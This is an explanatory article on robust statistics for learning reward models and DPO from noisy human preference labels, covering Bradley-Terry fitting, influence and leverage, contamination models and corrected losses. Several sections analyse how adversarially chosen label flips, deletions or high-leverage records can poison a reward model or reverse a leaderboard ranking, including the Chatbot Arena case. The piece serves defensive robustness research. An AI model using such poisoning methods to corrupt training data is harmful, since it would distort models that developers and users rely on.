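# Robust statistics for learning from noisy human feedback

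## How rewards are fitted to human preferences, and what an outlier is

Learning from human feedback, a standard practice for large language models, trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these marks to fit a reward function, which gives every answer a score, and then train the model to produce answers that score highly. Some marks are wrong because annotators hurry, misread, guess or occasionally lie. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that over 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, is inconsistent. The usual fitting method nevertheless treats all marks as equally reliable.

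Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when part of the data is bad. Peter Huber, Frank Hampel and John Tukey developed much of it from the 1960s on, mostly for measurements such as lengths, temperatures and incomes, where a bad value often lies far from the others. Nobody can recognise a bad preference by its size, because a preference is a single bit and, under the standard model, honest people sometimes pick the worse answer.

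### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison consists of a prompt, two outputs and a label saying which output the annotator preferred. The label may also come from an expert, from another AI system or from an automatic checker. To turn labels into scores, developers nearly always use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired contests. In the Bradley-Terry model each output has a hidden reward r, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

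P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

A reward difference of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance and a difference of 4.6 gives it 99%. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. It also describes the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, so there is no guarantee that real annotators err in the proportions the logistic curve predicts.

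The rewards are unknown, and the usual way to find them is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function under which the recorded labels are most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the canonical implementation of a reward model. Let z be the reward gap of a comparison: the fitted reward of the output labelled better minus that of the other output. The probability of the recorded label is σ(z), and maximising the product of these probabilities over the dataset is the same as minimising the sum of

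−log σ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)).

This is the logistic loss, and the whole procedure is logistic regression (the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes) applied to reward differences.

Suppose that 100 people compare the same two answers and 90 of them prefer A. If d = r(A) − r(B), then 90 comparisons have z = d and ten have z = −d, and the total loss is 90 log(1 + exp(−d)) + 10 log(1 + exp(d)). The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, σ(d) = 0.9, which gives d = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The ten votes for B need not be mistakes, because if the true gap is 2.20, one honest vote in ten goes to B.

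If someone reverses ten of A's wins, the record becomes 80 to 20 and the fitted gap falls to ln 4 = 1.39. We would expect exactly this record from 100 honest people if A were only moderately better.

### Preferences without a separate reward model

In the classical pipeline the developers train the reward function first and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that fits the language model to the comparisons in one step. It rests on a short piece of algebra, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, set out as follows. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model assigns to each answer a probability proportional to

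(reference probability) × exp(reward / β).

Solved for the reward, this gives

reward = β log(model probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when the two rewards are subtracted. The remaining reward gap depends only on the language model's own output probabilities, and DPO puts that gap into the same logistic loss.

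For the 90–10 pair, a gap of ln 9 with β = 1 means that the trained model's odds of producing A rather than B are nine times the reference model's odds. With β = 0.1, the factor is nine to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion. Factors like this are more plausible than they look, because the probability of a long answer is a product of many small numbers. Ten flipped labels change the factor at β = 1 from nine to four. Reward models and DPO use the same loss, so most of what follows applies to both.

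### Robustness on five numbers

The vocabulary of robust statistics is easiest to learn on ordinary measurements. For example, the measurements 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and median of 4. If a typist enters the 6 as 600, the mean jumps to 122.8 but the median stays at 4.

The mean and the median are both M-estimators, Huber's term for estimates that minimise a sum of losses, with one loss per observation. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation* (Kobayashi, 2025) equivalently defines an M-estimate as the value at which the contributions of all observations add up to zero. Each observation contributes its signed distance from the estimate when the estimate is the mean, and only the sign of that distance when it is the median.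 Maximum likelihood is also an M-estimator, with the negative log-probability of each observation as its loss.

Hampel's influence function measures the rate at which an estimate moves when a small share of data of one kind joins the sample. If the mean is 4, data at 600 has an influence of 600 − 4 = 596 on it, so a 1% share of such data moves the mean by about 6. This influence grows without limit as the bad value grows. For the median the influence is bounded, and a value of 600 still shifts the median, but only as much as a value of 7 would. An estimator is redescending if the influence of a data point falls to zero as the point becomes more extreme. Tukey's biweight is the standard example. Observations near the centre contribute almost their full distance from it, those further out contribute a shrinking share, and those beyond a chosen cutoff contribute nothing, so the 600 would have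 no effect.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate useless. In a sample of five, one bad value can move the mean by any amount, but it takes three to do the same to the median. As samples grow, the breakdown point approaches zero for the mean and one half for the median.

Robustness is of little use if the estimate is wrong on good data. An estimator that always returns 4, for example, has a perfect breakdown point. Fisher consistency rules out such an estimator. It means that, given unlimited data from the assumed model, the estimator returns the true value. The median is Fisher consistent for the centre of a symmetric bell curve but not for average income, because incomes are skewed and the median stays below the average however many people the survey covers.

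### When every observation is one bit

A preference label is either zero or one, so an outlier can't be identified by its distance from the other labels. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) remark in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model* that any other response value would stand out at once as a typing error. A label can be an outlier only relative to a fitted model, when it contradicts a prediction that the model makes with confidence.

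The slope of the logistic loss determines how strongly such a label affects the fitted rewards. Each comparison pushes its own reward gap z upwards with a gradient weight of σ(−z), which equals one minus the predicted probability of the recorded label.

| Reward gap z | Predicted probability of the recorded label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.60 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
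| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2.20 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| −4.60 | 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The loss grows linearly on the negative side and the weight never exceeds 1, so maximum likelihood on preferences behaves more like the median than like the mean. But the labels that contradict the fit most strongly still get the largest weight. Fujisawa and colleagues showed that in DPO, as the implicit reward of a wrongly rejected answer goes to infinity, the influence of the flipped label stays bounded but tends to a constant above zero. DPO is therefore not redescending. Several later sections cover losses that are redescending.

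In the 90–10 example, the influence function is a vote's gradient weight divided by the curvature of the average loss, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A vote for B has weight 0.9 and influence −10, and a vote for A has weight 0.1 and influence 1.11. One more vote for B lowers the gap from 2.197 to 2.102, while one more vote for A raises it only to 2.208. A dissenting vote has nine times the influence of an agreeing one, and at 99 to 1 it would have 99 times the influence.

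Giving the dissenting votes less weight, without a correction, breaks Fisher consistency. If the ten votes for B count half, the fit is to 90 votes against 5, which gives a gap of ln 18 = 2.89. If all 100 votes were honest, that estimate is wrong, and more data will not fix it. Discarding the ten votes makes the fitted gap infinite. *Robust Inference with Binary Data* (Victoria-Feser, 2002), which builds on the general theory of Huber and Hampel, solves this by subtracting from each vote's contribution its expected value under the model. This correction is needed whenever the weight depends on the label, and in the example it brings the estimate back to ln 9.

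It also brings back the sensitivity to flips, which is unavoidable for a single pair. The only information in 100 votes on one pair is the share that favors each output. A Fisher consistent estimator must turn a share of 0.9 into a reward gap of ln 9 and a share of 0.8 into a gap of ln 4, because those are the true gaps for which unlimited honest data would show those shares. This requirement determines the estimator completely, so it can't be adjusted to resist flips. Protection has to come from information outside the pair, such as a known rate of label reversal, or other comparisons that can bear on the same reward through features the outputs have in common.

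### Leverage

Real reward functions do share features. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the prompt and output, with coefficients θ. For a language model, as Chowdhury and colleagues note, one can take the network's activations just before its last layer as the features and the last layer's weights as θ. Each comparison then pushes θ by

σ(−z) × (features of the preferred output − features of the other output).

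The first factor is the gradient weight, which cannot exceed 1, but the second has no upper limit. Leverage is the statistical term for the pull an observation has because its features are extreme.

Suppose there is one feature, and in each of 100 comparisons answer A has one unit more of it than answer B. Annotators prefer A 90 times, so θ = 2.20. Now add one comparison in which the annotator prefers an answer with 20 units less of the feature. That single label lowers θ to 0.85, whereas the same label on a pair that differs by one unit would have lowered it to 2.10. If the difference is 50 units, θ falls to 0.03. Beyond 80 units θ turns negative, so the fitted reward ranks B above A in all 100 of the original comparisons.

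If the gradient weight were capped lower, say at one half, the bad comparison could still do the same damage with features twice as extreme. A weight that falls to zero for confident contradictions doesn't always prevent the damage either. If the fit so far attaches no reward to the extreme feature, the predicted reward gap is near zero, the weight is near one half, and the push still grows with the feature difference. Fujisawa and colleagues' proof that their loss is redescending assumes that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded, which means it assumes that leverage is limited.

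Victoria-Feser therefore multiplies two weights, one for surprising labels and one for extreme features. In her simulations with 100 or 50 observations, reversing 1% of the labels could bias maximum likelihood, and moving 1% of the observations to extreme feature values probably would. Her doubly weighted estimator withstood at least 3% of either. The damage varied a good deal with the true coefficients. In one of her two settings, reversing up to 5% of the labels in samples of 100 barely affected any of the estimators, and she has no explanation for the difference.

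### Breakdown towards zero

Added bad observations can break logistic regression by shrinking its slopes toward zero, whereas they break an estimate of a length by making it grow without limit. Croux and colleagues proved that the maximum likelihood estimate for logistic regression stays within a finite bound for any fixed number of added points, provided the two kinds of label overlap in the original sample, meaning that no setting of the coefficients predicts every label correctly. But two added observations per feature are enough to bring all the slopes as close to zero as an adversary likes, whatever the sample size, so the breakdown point goes to zero as the sample grows.

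Adding two observations per feature, both at the same very distant point but with opposite labels, can drive every slope in a logistic regression towards zero. Any slope that is not tiny gives a confident prediction at that point, and one of the two labels contradicts it, which produces an enormous loss. Setting all coefficients to zero gives a loss of only log 2 per observation, so the best fit has slopes near zero. The most harmful points, called bad leverage points, have extreme features and a label on the wrong side of the fit. In a classic medical dataset of 39 observations, the two slopes were about 5 before one such point was added. As the point moved outwards, both slopes went to zero and the share of correctly classified observations came close to 50%.

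This kind of breakdown is easy to miss because coefficients that have shrunk to zero come with ordinary-looking standard errors. When logistic coefficients grow very large, their standard errors do too, so the analyst can see that something is wrong. The theorem requires features of unlimited size, which a reward model with normalised features does not have, but the arithmetic of the one-feature example still applies at whatever feature differences the data contain.

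Replacing data has a different effect from adding it. If the ten votes for B in the 90–10 pair are relabelled as votes for A, the record becomes 100 to 0 and the fitted gap becomes infinite. Croux and colleagues cite a more general result. Andreas Christmann showed in 1994 that for every sensible estimator, robust or not, the number of replacements needed to send the estimate to infinity equals the number of observations in the overlap.

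### How many flips reverse a ranking

A shrunken reward can still be useful. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking. This is true when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is less true when training penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, because the size of the gap between rewards then determines how far the model moves. A reversed ranking is still the clearest failure, so breakdown for preferences can be defined as the number of bad labels it takes to rank the worse output above the better one.

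That number depends on the margin. In the 90–10 pair, 40 flips produce a tie and 41 reverse the order. In a 55–45 pair, 6 flips are enough to reverse it. In general, an adversary has to flip a share of the votes slightly larger than the winner's share minus one half. For any estimator that follows the majority, the breakdown point therefore goes to zero as the margin does, so there is no general figure like the median's one half.

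Removing very few votes can change a public ranking of language models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, and a Bradley-Terry fit with one score per model turns the votes into a leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to search for the most influential votes, then deleted them and refitted the scores. Deleting two of 57,477 votes changed the model in first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. Flipping a vote has more effect than deleting it, because a flip changes the difference in votes by two and a deletion changes it by one. Both deleted votes were losses to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, so they are outliers in the sense above, labels that contradict a confident prediction. The paper also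 used GPT-5.1 as a second judge, and it predicted that a typical user would have voted the other way both times, though the voters may have had reasons for their choices.

The narrow margin at the top explains much of this. With all the runner-up's games removed, changing the leader took 38 deletions, and with the second to fifth models removed, it took 63. On MT-bench, a smaller set of 80 designed questions judged mostly by graduate students, it took 92 deletions out of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Careless and targeted errors also differ widely in their effect. Deleting a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, left the same model in first place in 77 of 100 trials.

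## Models of wrong labels, from random flips to an adaptive adversary

The harm from bad labels depends on how they are chosen as well as how many there are, as the Chatbot Arena deletions show. A contamination model is a set of assumptions about how honest labels arise, what alters some of them, and how much an attacker knows when altering them. The models below run roughly from weakest to strongest, although some adjacent models overlap without either containing the other.

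### Disagreement that the standard model expects

Under the Bradley-Terry model, honest annotators can often vote for the worse output. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model with known rewards, and 33.6% of them differed from those of a noiseless judge, although the simulation had no careless or dishonest annotators. Maximum likelihood allows for such labels, and their effect averages out as data accumulate.

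This makes published noise rates hard to interpret. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, but they count both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise, and the ambiguous ones alone could produce a rate that high.

The model suits comparisons between two competent answers that differ slightly in quality, where people disagree about which is better. It doesn't suit cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can produce a cycle, because the three reward gaps around it must add up to zero and so can't all be positive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons, and lists annotators with different tastes as another violation of the model.

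### Uniform random flips

In the random-flip model, annotators form their preferences as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and each label is then reversed with the same probability e, independently of everything else. This describes accidental misclicks, but not the errors of tired annotators who misjudge mainly long answers. Chowdhury and colleagues use this model with e below one half. They assume that the learner knows e, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Experimenters often create such noise deliberately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, follows a standard protocol of picking a fixed share of pairs at random and swapping their labels.

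Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers A. The recorded label favours A if the annotator preferred A and no flip occurred, which has probability (1 − e)p, or if the annotator preferred B and a flip occurred, which has probability e(1 − p). Adding the two gives the flip formula:

observed probability = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the observed probability is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Maximum likelihood gives a gap of ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52 instead of 2.20. Liang and colleagues proved that plain DPO converges to this distorted probability, so more data won't help.

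The formula can also be written as

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

As long as e is below one half, the observed majority label matches the true one, but its margin is smaller. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the majority reverses. Flipping 10% of labels at random has the same effect as replacing 20% of them with coin tosses.

Large gaps shrink more than small ones, as the figures for a flip rate of 10% show.

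| True share preferring A | True gap | Observed share | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89% | 2.11 |
| approaching 100% | unlimited | approaching 90% | approaching 2.20 |

Flips therefore do more than rescale the rewards. They preserve the order of outputs that annotators compare directly, but they can reverse the order of other outputs. Suppose annotators compare only A with B, B with C, and D with C. A's true reward is 2.20 above B's, B's is 2.20 above C's, and D's is 5 above C's, so D is the best output. With 10% flips, the fit shrinks each gap of 2.20 to about 1.52, which places A 3.03 above C. It cannot place D more than 2.20 above C, so it ranks A above D however good D is.

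In ordinary classification, errors may be more common in one direction, as when a spam filter's users miss spam more often than they flag good mail. Liang and colleagues argue that comparisons between two outputs need only one error rate, because swapping the outputs' positions also swaps the labels. This argument holds if the outputs appear on the screen in random order.

### When the flip rate depends on the comparison

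Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give every comparison its own flip rate. They keep the two stages, an honest preference followed by a possible flip, and the flip formula still holds with the comparison's own rate in place of e. They model the rate as a logistic function of three kinds of feature:

- the length of the answers, because long ones tire the reader;
- their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, as a sign of difficulty;
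- the rewards of the two answers under the current model, and the difference between them.

An error rate can exceed one half, for example when a fluent answer contains a factual error that 60% of annotators overlook but would otherwise have penalised. If p = 0.9 for the correct answer and e = 0.6, the observed share preferring the correct answer is 0.42 and the fitted gap is −0.32, so the model ranks the wrong answer higher.

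*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) defines Massart noise, also called bounded noise, as a flip probability that may depend on the example, even adversarially, but never exceeds a limit η of at most one half. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) gives an equivalent description, in which each label is selected at random with probability η and an adversary who has not seen the sample decides whether to flip the selected labels. Annotators who skim long answers but still do better than chance fit this model.

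Bounded flips can still reverse a ranking. Suppose annotators compare X and Y only with a third output, Z. X truly beats Z 90% of the time and Y beats Z 80% of the time, so their log-odds of winning are 2.20 and 1.39, and X leads by 0.81. If 20% of the labels flip in comparisons involving X and none flip in the others, X's observed win rate falls to 74% and its fitted log-odds fall to 1.05, which ranks it below Y. If 20% of the labels flipped for both outputs, Y's log-odds would fall to 0.75 and X would still rank first.

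Theorists have studied Massart noise mainly for halfspaces, which are classifiers that predict the sign of a weighted sum of features. A linear reward function is a classifier of this kind when it predicts which of two outputs is better. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) points out that if η is bounded away from one half, learning takes essentially as much data as it would without noise. Computation is harder, however. The 2020 hardness paper cites an efficient algorithm whose guaranteed error rate is just above η, which may be far higher than the average flip rate. These results also assume that each example has one correct label. If that label is the better output, Bradley-Terry disagreement counts as flips whose rate depends on the comparison. The rate approaches one half for near-ties, so no limit below one half covers it.

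### Telling flips from a smaller gap

The flip rate of a single pair is not identifiable, meaning that different flip rates can produce the same data. An observed 82% share of votes for A is expected from a true share of 90% with 10% flips, 82% with no flips, or 100% with 18% flips, and collecting more votes cannot distinguish these cases. Inspecting the dissenting votes doesn't help either. In the first case, 18 votes in 100 go to B on average, of which nine are honest and nine are flipped votes for A.

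Rewards shared across pairs offer one way to estimate the flip rate. In the chain above, A leads B and B leads C by a fitted gap of 1.52 each. Without flips, A would lead C by 3.03 and win 95% of direct comparisons, but with 10% flips it wins only 89%. Only one flip rate below one half matches all three observed shares, so an analyst with unlimited data could identify it. With 100 votes per pair, however, a six-point difference is about two standard errors. The method also requires the logistic curve to be exactly right, because an analyst would mistake any departure from it for flips.

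When label error rates vary between comparisons, the model also has to relate those rates through the comparisons' features. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, note that example-specific rates are unidentifiable, so they assume that similar examples have similar rates. The standard assumption is still that all examples share one set of rates. According to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), this assumption has worked in practice even where the noise may vary.

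On very clear pairs, where practically everyone prefers A, the observed share of labels for B is the flip rate, e. The label-noise literature calls such examples anchor points, and *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) uses them to learn noise rates. In an example of a clear pair from *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one of the two responses changes the time to 2 PM. If people make fewer mistakes on clear pairs than on hard ones, a rate measured on clear pairs will be too low for the rest.

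Clean validation labels are another remedy. If trusted annotators give A 90% of their votes and the main dataset gives it 82%, the flip formula yields e = (0.90 − 0.82) / (2 × 0.90 − 1) = 0.1. If "clean" instead means that the trusted labels always name the better output, the same formula gives e = 0.18, which counts honest dissent as error.

Pan and colleagues extend this idea to rates that vary by example, for good-or-bad feedback on single answers. They train a network to predict the rates, use these to convert noisy labels into estimates of the true preferences, and adjust the network until the converted data resemble a small clean set. They prove that the predicted rates converge to the true rates if the estimated preferences converge to the true preferences for every input. A small clean set cannot ensure that condition by itself.

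Repeated labels sometimes reveal the error rate. More votes from different people only make the 82% figure more precise. But if one person has a stable preference and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking them twice produces contradictory answers in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, and we can calculate the error rate from that. The calculation fails if the preference itself wavers. Classification is easier because each item has one correct class, so any disagreement means at least one label is wrong. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) builds on theorems by Joseph Kruskal to work out when several noisy labels per item determine the noise rates.

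One ambiguity remains even with shared rewards and repeated labels. A flip rate of 10% produces the same data as a flip rate of 90% with every preference reversed, so the analyst has to assume that the flip rate e is below one half.

### Simulated teachers

Robotics researchers often avoid the identification problem by simulating the annotator. The simulator knows the true reward of every step a robot takes, and it labels pairs of short movement clips. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six such teachers. The oracle always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, and each of the others departs from it in one respect:

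- The stochastic teacher draws its preferences from a Bradley-Terry model.
- The mistaken teacher flips 10% of the oracle's labels.
- The myopic teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the end of the clip counts most.
- The skipping teacher discards a pair if neither clip earns enough reward.
- The equal teacher marks clips with similar rewards as tied.

The stochastic teacher follows the model that a Bradley-Terry fit assumes, so its errors make the data less informative but do not contaminate the fit. The myopic teacher is far more damaging where it errs. Suppose one clip earns a reward of 1 in each of its first 40 steps and nothing in its last ten, while another earns nothing until its last ten steps, when it earns 1 per step. The true totals are 40 and 10, but the myopic totals are 3.4 and 6.5. The teacher picks the worse clip every time, a flip rate of 100% on this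 comparison, so repeating the question does not expose the error.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on walking and manipulation tasks. Both did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal teachers but often poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. They caution that perhaps no single teacher matches real human behaviour. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted these teachers to good-or-bad labels and applied a randomly chosen noise type to each label, altering 16% of labels at one setting and 28% at another.

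Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) simulate a harsher kind of noise in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. Their "irrational" noise reverses the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward differences, where errors are least likely under the Bradley-Terry model. They tested it on a simulated running robot, using the standard loss to learn the reward from the labels. With 6.25% of labels reversed, the robot earned 94% as much reward as one trained on the true reward. This fell to 84% with 12.5% reversed and 9% with 25% reversed, though individual runs varied widely. If 25% of labels had instead been flipped uniformly at random, the better clip in every pair would still have been more likely to be preferred.

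### Sparse shifts of the reward gap

For their theory, Bukharin and colleagues add a separate shift δ to the reward gap of each comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + δ).

The shift is zero for most comparisons. For the others it may take any fixed value up to some limit, and an adversary may choose which comparisons to shift and by how much. With a true gap of 2.20, a shift of −4.39 lowers the probability of preferring A from 90% to 10%.

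The researchers consider this harder than random flips, and it is in one respect, because the errors need not follow any distribution. But they also require the number of shifted comparisons to grow more slowly than the dataset. For example, 10 of the first 100 comparisons might be shifted and 100 of the first 10,000, so the bad share falls from 10% to 1% and eventually towards zero. This assumption fits one faulty batch in a growing dataset, but not a vendor whose staff carelessly mislabel a steady 10% of comparisons. Uniform flips describe the vendor's errors well.

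When they applied their method to Anthropic's dialogue data, it assigned a nonzero shift to 1.2% of the comparisons. That is far below the share of inconsistent labels reported for the same dataset, but the two shares measure different things. The 1.2% depends on a tuning parameter that sets how readily the method classifies a comparison as an outlier.

### Huber contamination

Huber's model allows a constant share of bad data. Each record comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε, so that the data follow the mixture

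(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Here ε is the contamination fraction. The adversary may choose Q with full knowledge of P and the learning algorithm, as *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) specifies, but must choose it without seeing the sample. The number of bad records in a dataset of N is therefore εN only on average, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. This model fits automated accounts that submit prepared votes to a public comparison site, but not an employee who reads the finished dataset and edits the most influential records.

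Uniform flips are a special case, in which Q is the honest distribution with its labels reversed. In general Q covers the whole record, so the adversary can invent prompts and outputs with extreme features to exploit their leverage. Hired annotators usually cannot do this, because the developers choose the prompts and outputs they see. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies the corresponding case in regression, where the features are clean and only the responses are contaminated.

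A limit on the overall share of bad records does not protect any particular comparison. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 honest records, of which 90 compare A with B and 81 of those favour A. If 1,000 fake records that all favour B are added to that comparison, A's share drops from 90% to 7%, even though only 10% of the dataset is fake.

### Strong contamination

In the strong contamination model, the adversary sees the complete honest dataset and then replaces up to a share ε of it with anything. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that, unlike Huber's adversary, this one can adapt to the sample and can remove good data as well as add bad data.

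Suppose 100 votes split 90–10 in favor of A over B, and 10% of them can be corrupted. Ten random flips hit nine votes for A and one for B on average, which leaves A with 82 votes and a fitted gap of 1.52. Huber's adversary replaces ten votes with votes for B but cannot choose which ones to replace, so A keeps 81 on average and the gap is 1.45. The strong adversary can choose, so it replaces ten votes for A, which leaves 80 and a gap of 1.39. The three gaps are close because every vote for A has the same influence. They differ much more where some votes have far more influence than others, as on Chatbot Arena.

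The adaptive adversary model covers an insider with access to the finished dataset. It also covers ordinary carelessness that affects few enough records, but it is needlessly pessimistic in that case. It does not cover a misconception that nearly all annotators share, because that may affect almost every record.

An adversary of intermediate strength, between Huber's and the strong one, can both add and remove data but must choose the distorted distribution before the sample is drawn. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes this as contamination in total variation distance. According to *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), an adaptive adversary, who sees the sample, has no fundamental advantage over one who can make the same kinds of change without seeing it. The equivalence may require a larger sample, so an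 adaptive adversary can still do more harm at a given sample size.

Papers on human feedback sometimes use the name of one contamination model for another. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, say they use the standard Huber contamination model. But their formal assumption is strong contamination, in which an attacker inspects the dataset and then arbitrarily modifies up to εN records, including both the labels and the features of what the annotators compared. The name therefore understates their result, because a method that withstands strong contamination also withstands Huber contamination, apart from chance variation in the number of bad records. If a result proved only for Huber contamination were described as covering strong contamination, readers would expect protection that had not been proved.

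The last column of the table shows whether unlimited data of the same kind would remove the errors' effect on the fitted rewards.

| Model | Assumptions | Who or what chooses the errors | Can unlimited data remove their effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry disagreement | Honest labels follow the logistic curve | Chance, most often on close pairs | Yes, with ordinary maximum likelihood |
| Uniform random flips | Every label has the same flip rate, below one half | Chance | Yes, with a corrected loss and a known or identifiable rate; the ordinary fit stays distorted |
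| Comparison-dependent flips | Each comparison has its own flip rate; Massart noise limits it to below one half | Chance, at rates that content or an adversary may set | Under Massart noise, yes for the order of directly compared outputs; for the size of the gaps, only if the rates are identifiable |
| Stochastic teacher | Preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model | Chance | Yes |
| Mistaken teacher | A fixed share of the oracle's labels flip | Chance | Yes for the order of directly compared clips; the oracle has no finite reward gaps to recover |
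| Myopic teacher | The end of a clip counts more than the beginning | A fixed rule | No, the same errors recur |
| Sparse shifts | Few comparisons have a shifted gap, and their share goes to zero | Anyone, without a fixed pattern | Yes, with limits on the rewards and shifts |
| Huber contamination | A constant share ε comes from an arbitrary distribution | An adversary who has not seen the sample | Not in general |
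| Strong contamination | Up to a share ε of the records may change | An adversary who has seen the whole dataset | Not in general |

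## Correcting the fit for random flips

Uniform random flips are the easiest contamination to undo, because they distort every comparison by the same rule. An analyst who knows the flip rate e can build it into the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. Two recover the true reward gaps, while the third, a heuristic practitioners use, moves the fitted gaps further from the true ones.

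### Adding or subtracting the reward gap

Let L(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) be the logistic loss of a comparison with reward gap z. Reversing the label changes the sign of z, and a little algebra shows that it raises the loss by exactly z:

L(−z) = L(z) + z.

If the annotator's true label has gap z, a flip happens with probability e and adds z to the loss, so the expected loss is L(z) + ez instead of L(z). The extra term penalises large gaps, so maximum likelihood on labels with random flips makes the gaps too small.

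Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − e and the opposite label a weight of e. Machine learning researchers call this label smoothing. The loss simplifies to

(1 − e)L(z) + eL(−z) = L(z) + ez.

This is the same term that the flips have already added, so conservative DPO doubles up on the distortion.

Robust DPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, changes the sign of the second part and rescales:

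[(1 − e)L(z) − eL(−z)] / (1 − 2e) = L(z) − ez / (1 − 2e).

The method subtracts the penalty instead of adding it. The coefficient is larger than e because the method must compute the subtracted gap from the recorded labels, some of which have the wrong sign.

The third correction keeps maximum likelihood but applies it to the label as recorded. If s = σ(z) is the model's probability that the annotator preferred the output labelled better, the flip formula turns it into a probability for the record, and the loss is

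−log(e + (1 − 2e)s).

This is the noisy-label likelihood. The table shows all these losses applied to the familiar pair in which 90% of annotators prefer A and 10% of labels flip, so 82% of recorded labels favour A.

| Method | Loss | Fitted probability of preferring A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | L(z) | 82% | 1.52 |
| Conservative DPO | L(z) + ez | 75.6% | 1.13 |
| Robust DPO | L(z) − ez / (1 − 2e) | 90% | 2.20 |
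| Noisy-label likelihood | −log(e + (1 − 2e)s) | 90% | 2.20 |

Plain DPO would give the conservative result if 18% of the labels had flipped, which is the chance that two successive 10% flips leave a label reversed.

Conservative DPO is still useful because most preference datasets contain only one label per comparison. The plain loss on a single label keeps falling as z grows, so a flexible model can become almost certain of a label that is wrong. The conservative loss is lowest at z = ln((1 − e)/e), which is 2.20 for e = 0.1, and rises beyond that point. This discourages memorising, but it doesn't correct the average.

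### A biased loss can still give the right answer

The main property of robust DPO is that its loss on noisy labels is an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on clean ones. To prove it, let z be the gap of the label the annotator intended, and write c for e/(1 − 2e). The recorded gap is z with probability 1 − e and −z with probability e, so the expected loss is

(1 − e)[L(z) − cz] + e[L(−z) + cz]

= (1 − e)L(z) + e[L(z) + z] − (1 − 2e)cz

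= L(z) + ez − ez

= L(z).

This holds for every value of z, and so for every reward function. With enough data, minimising the robust loss on noisy labels gives the same rewards as minimising the ordinary loss on clean labels.
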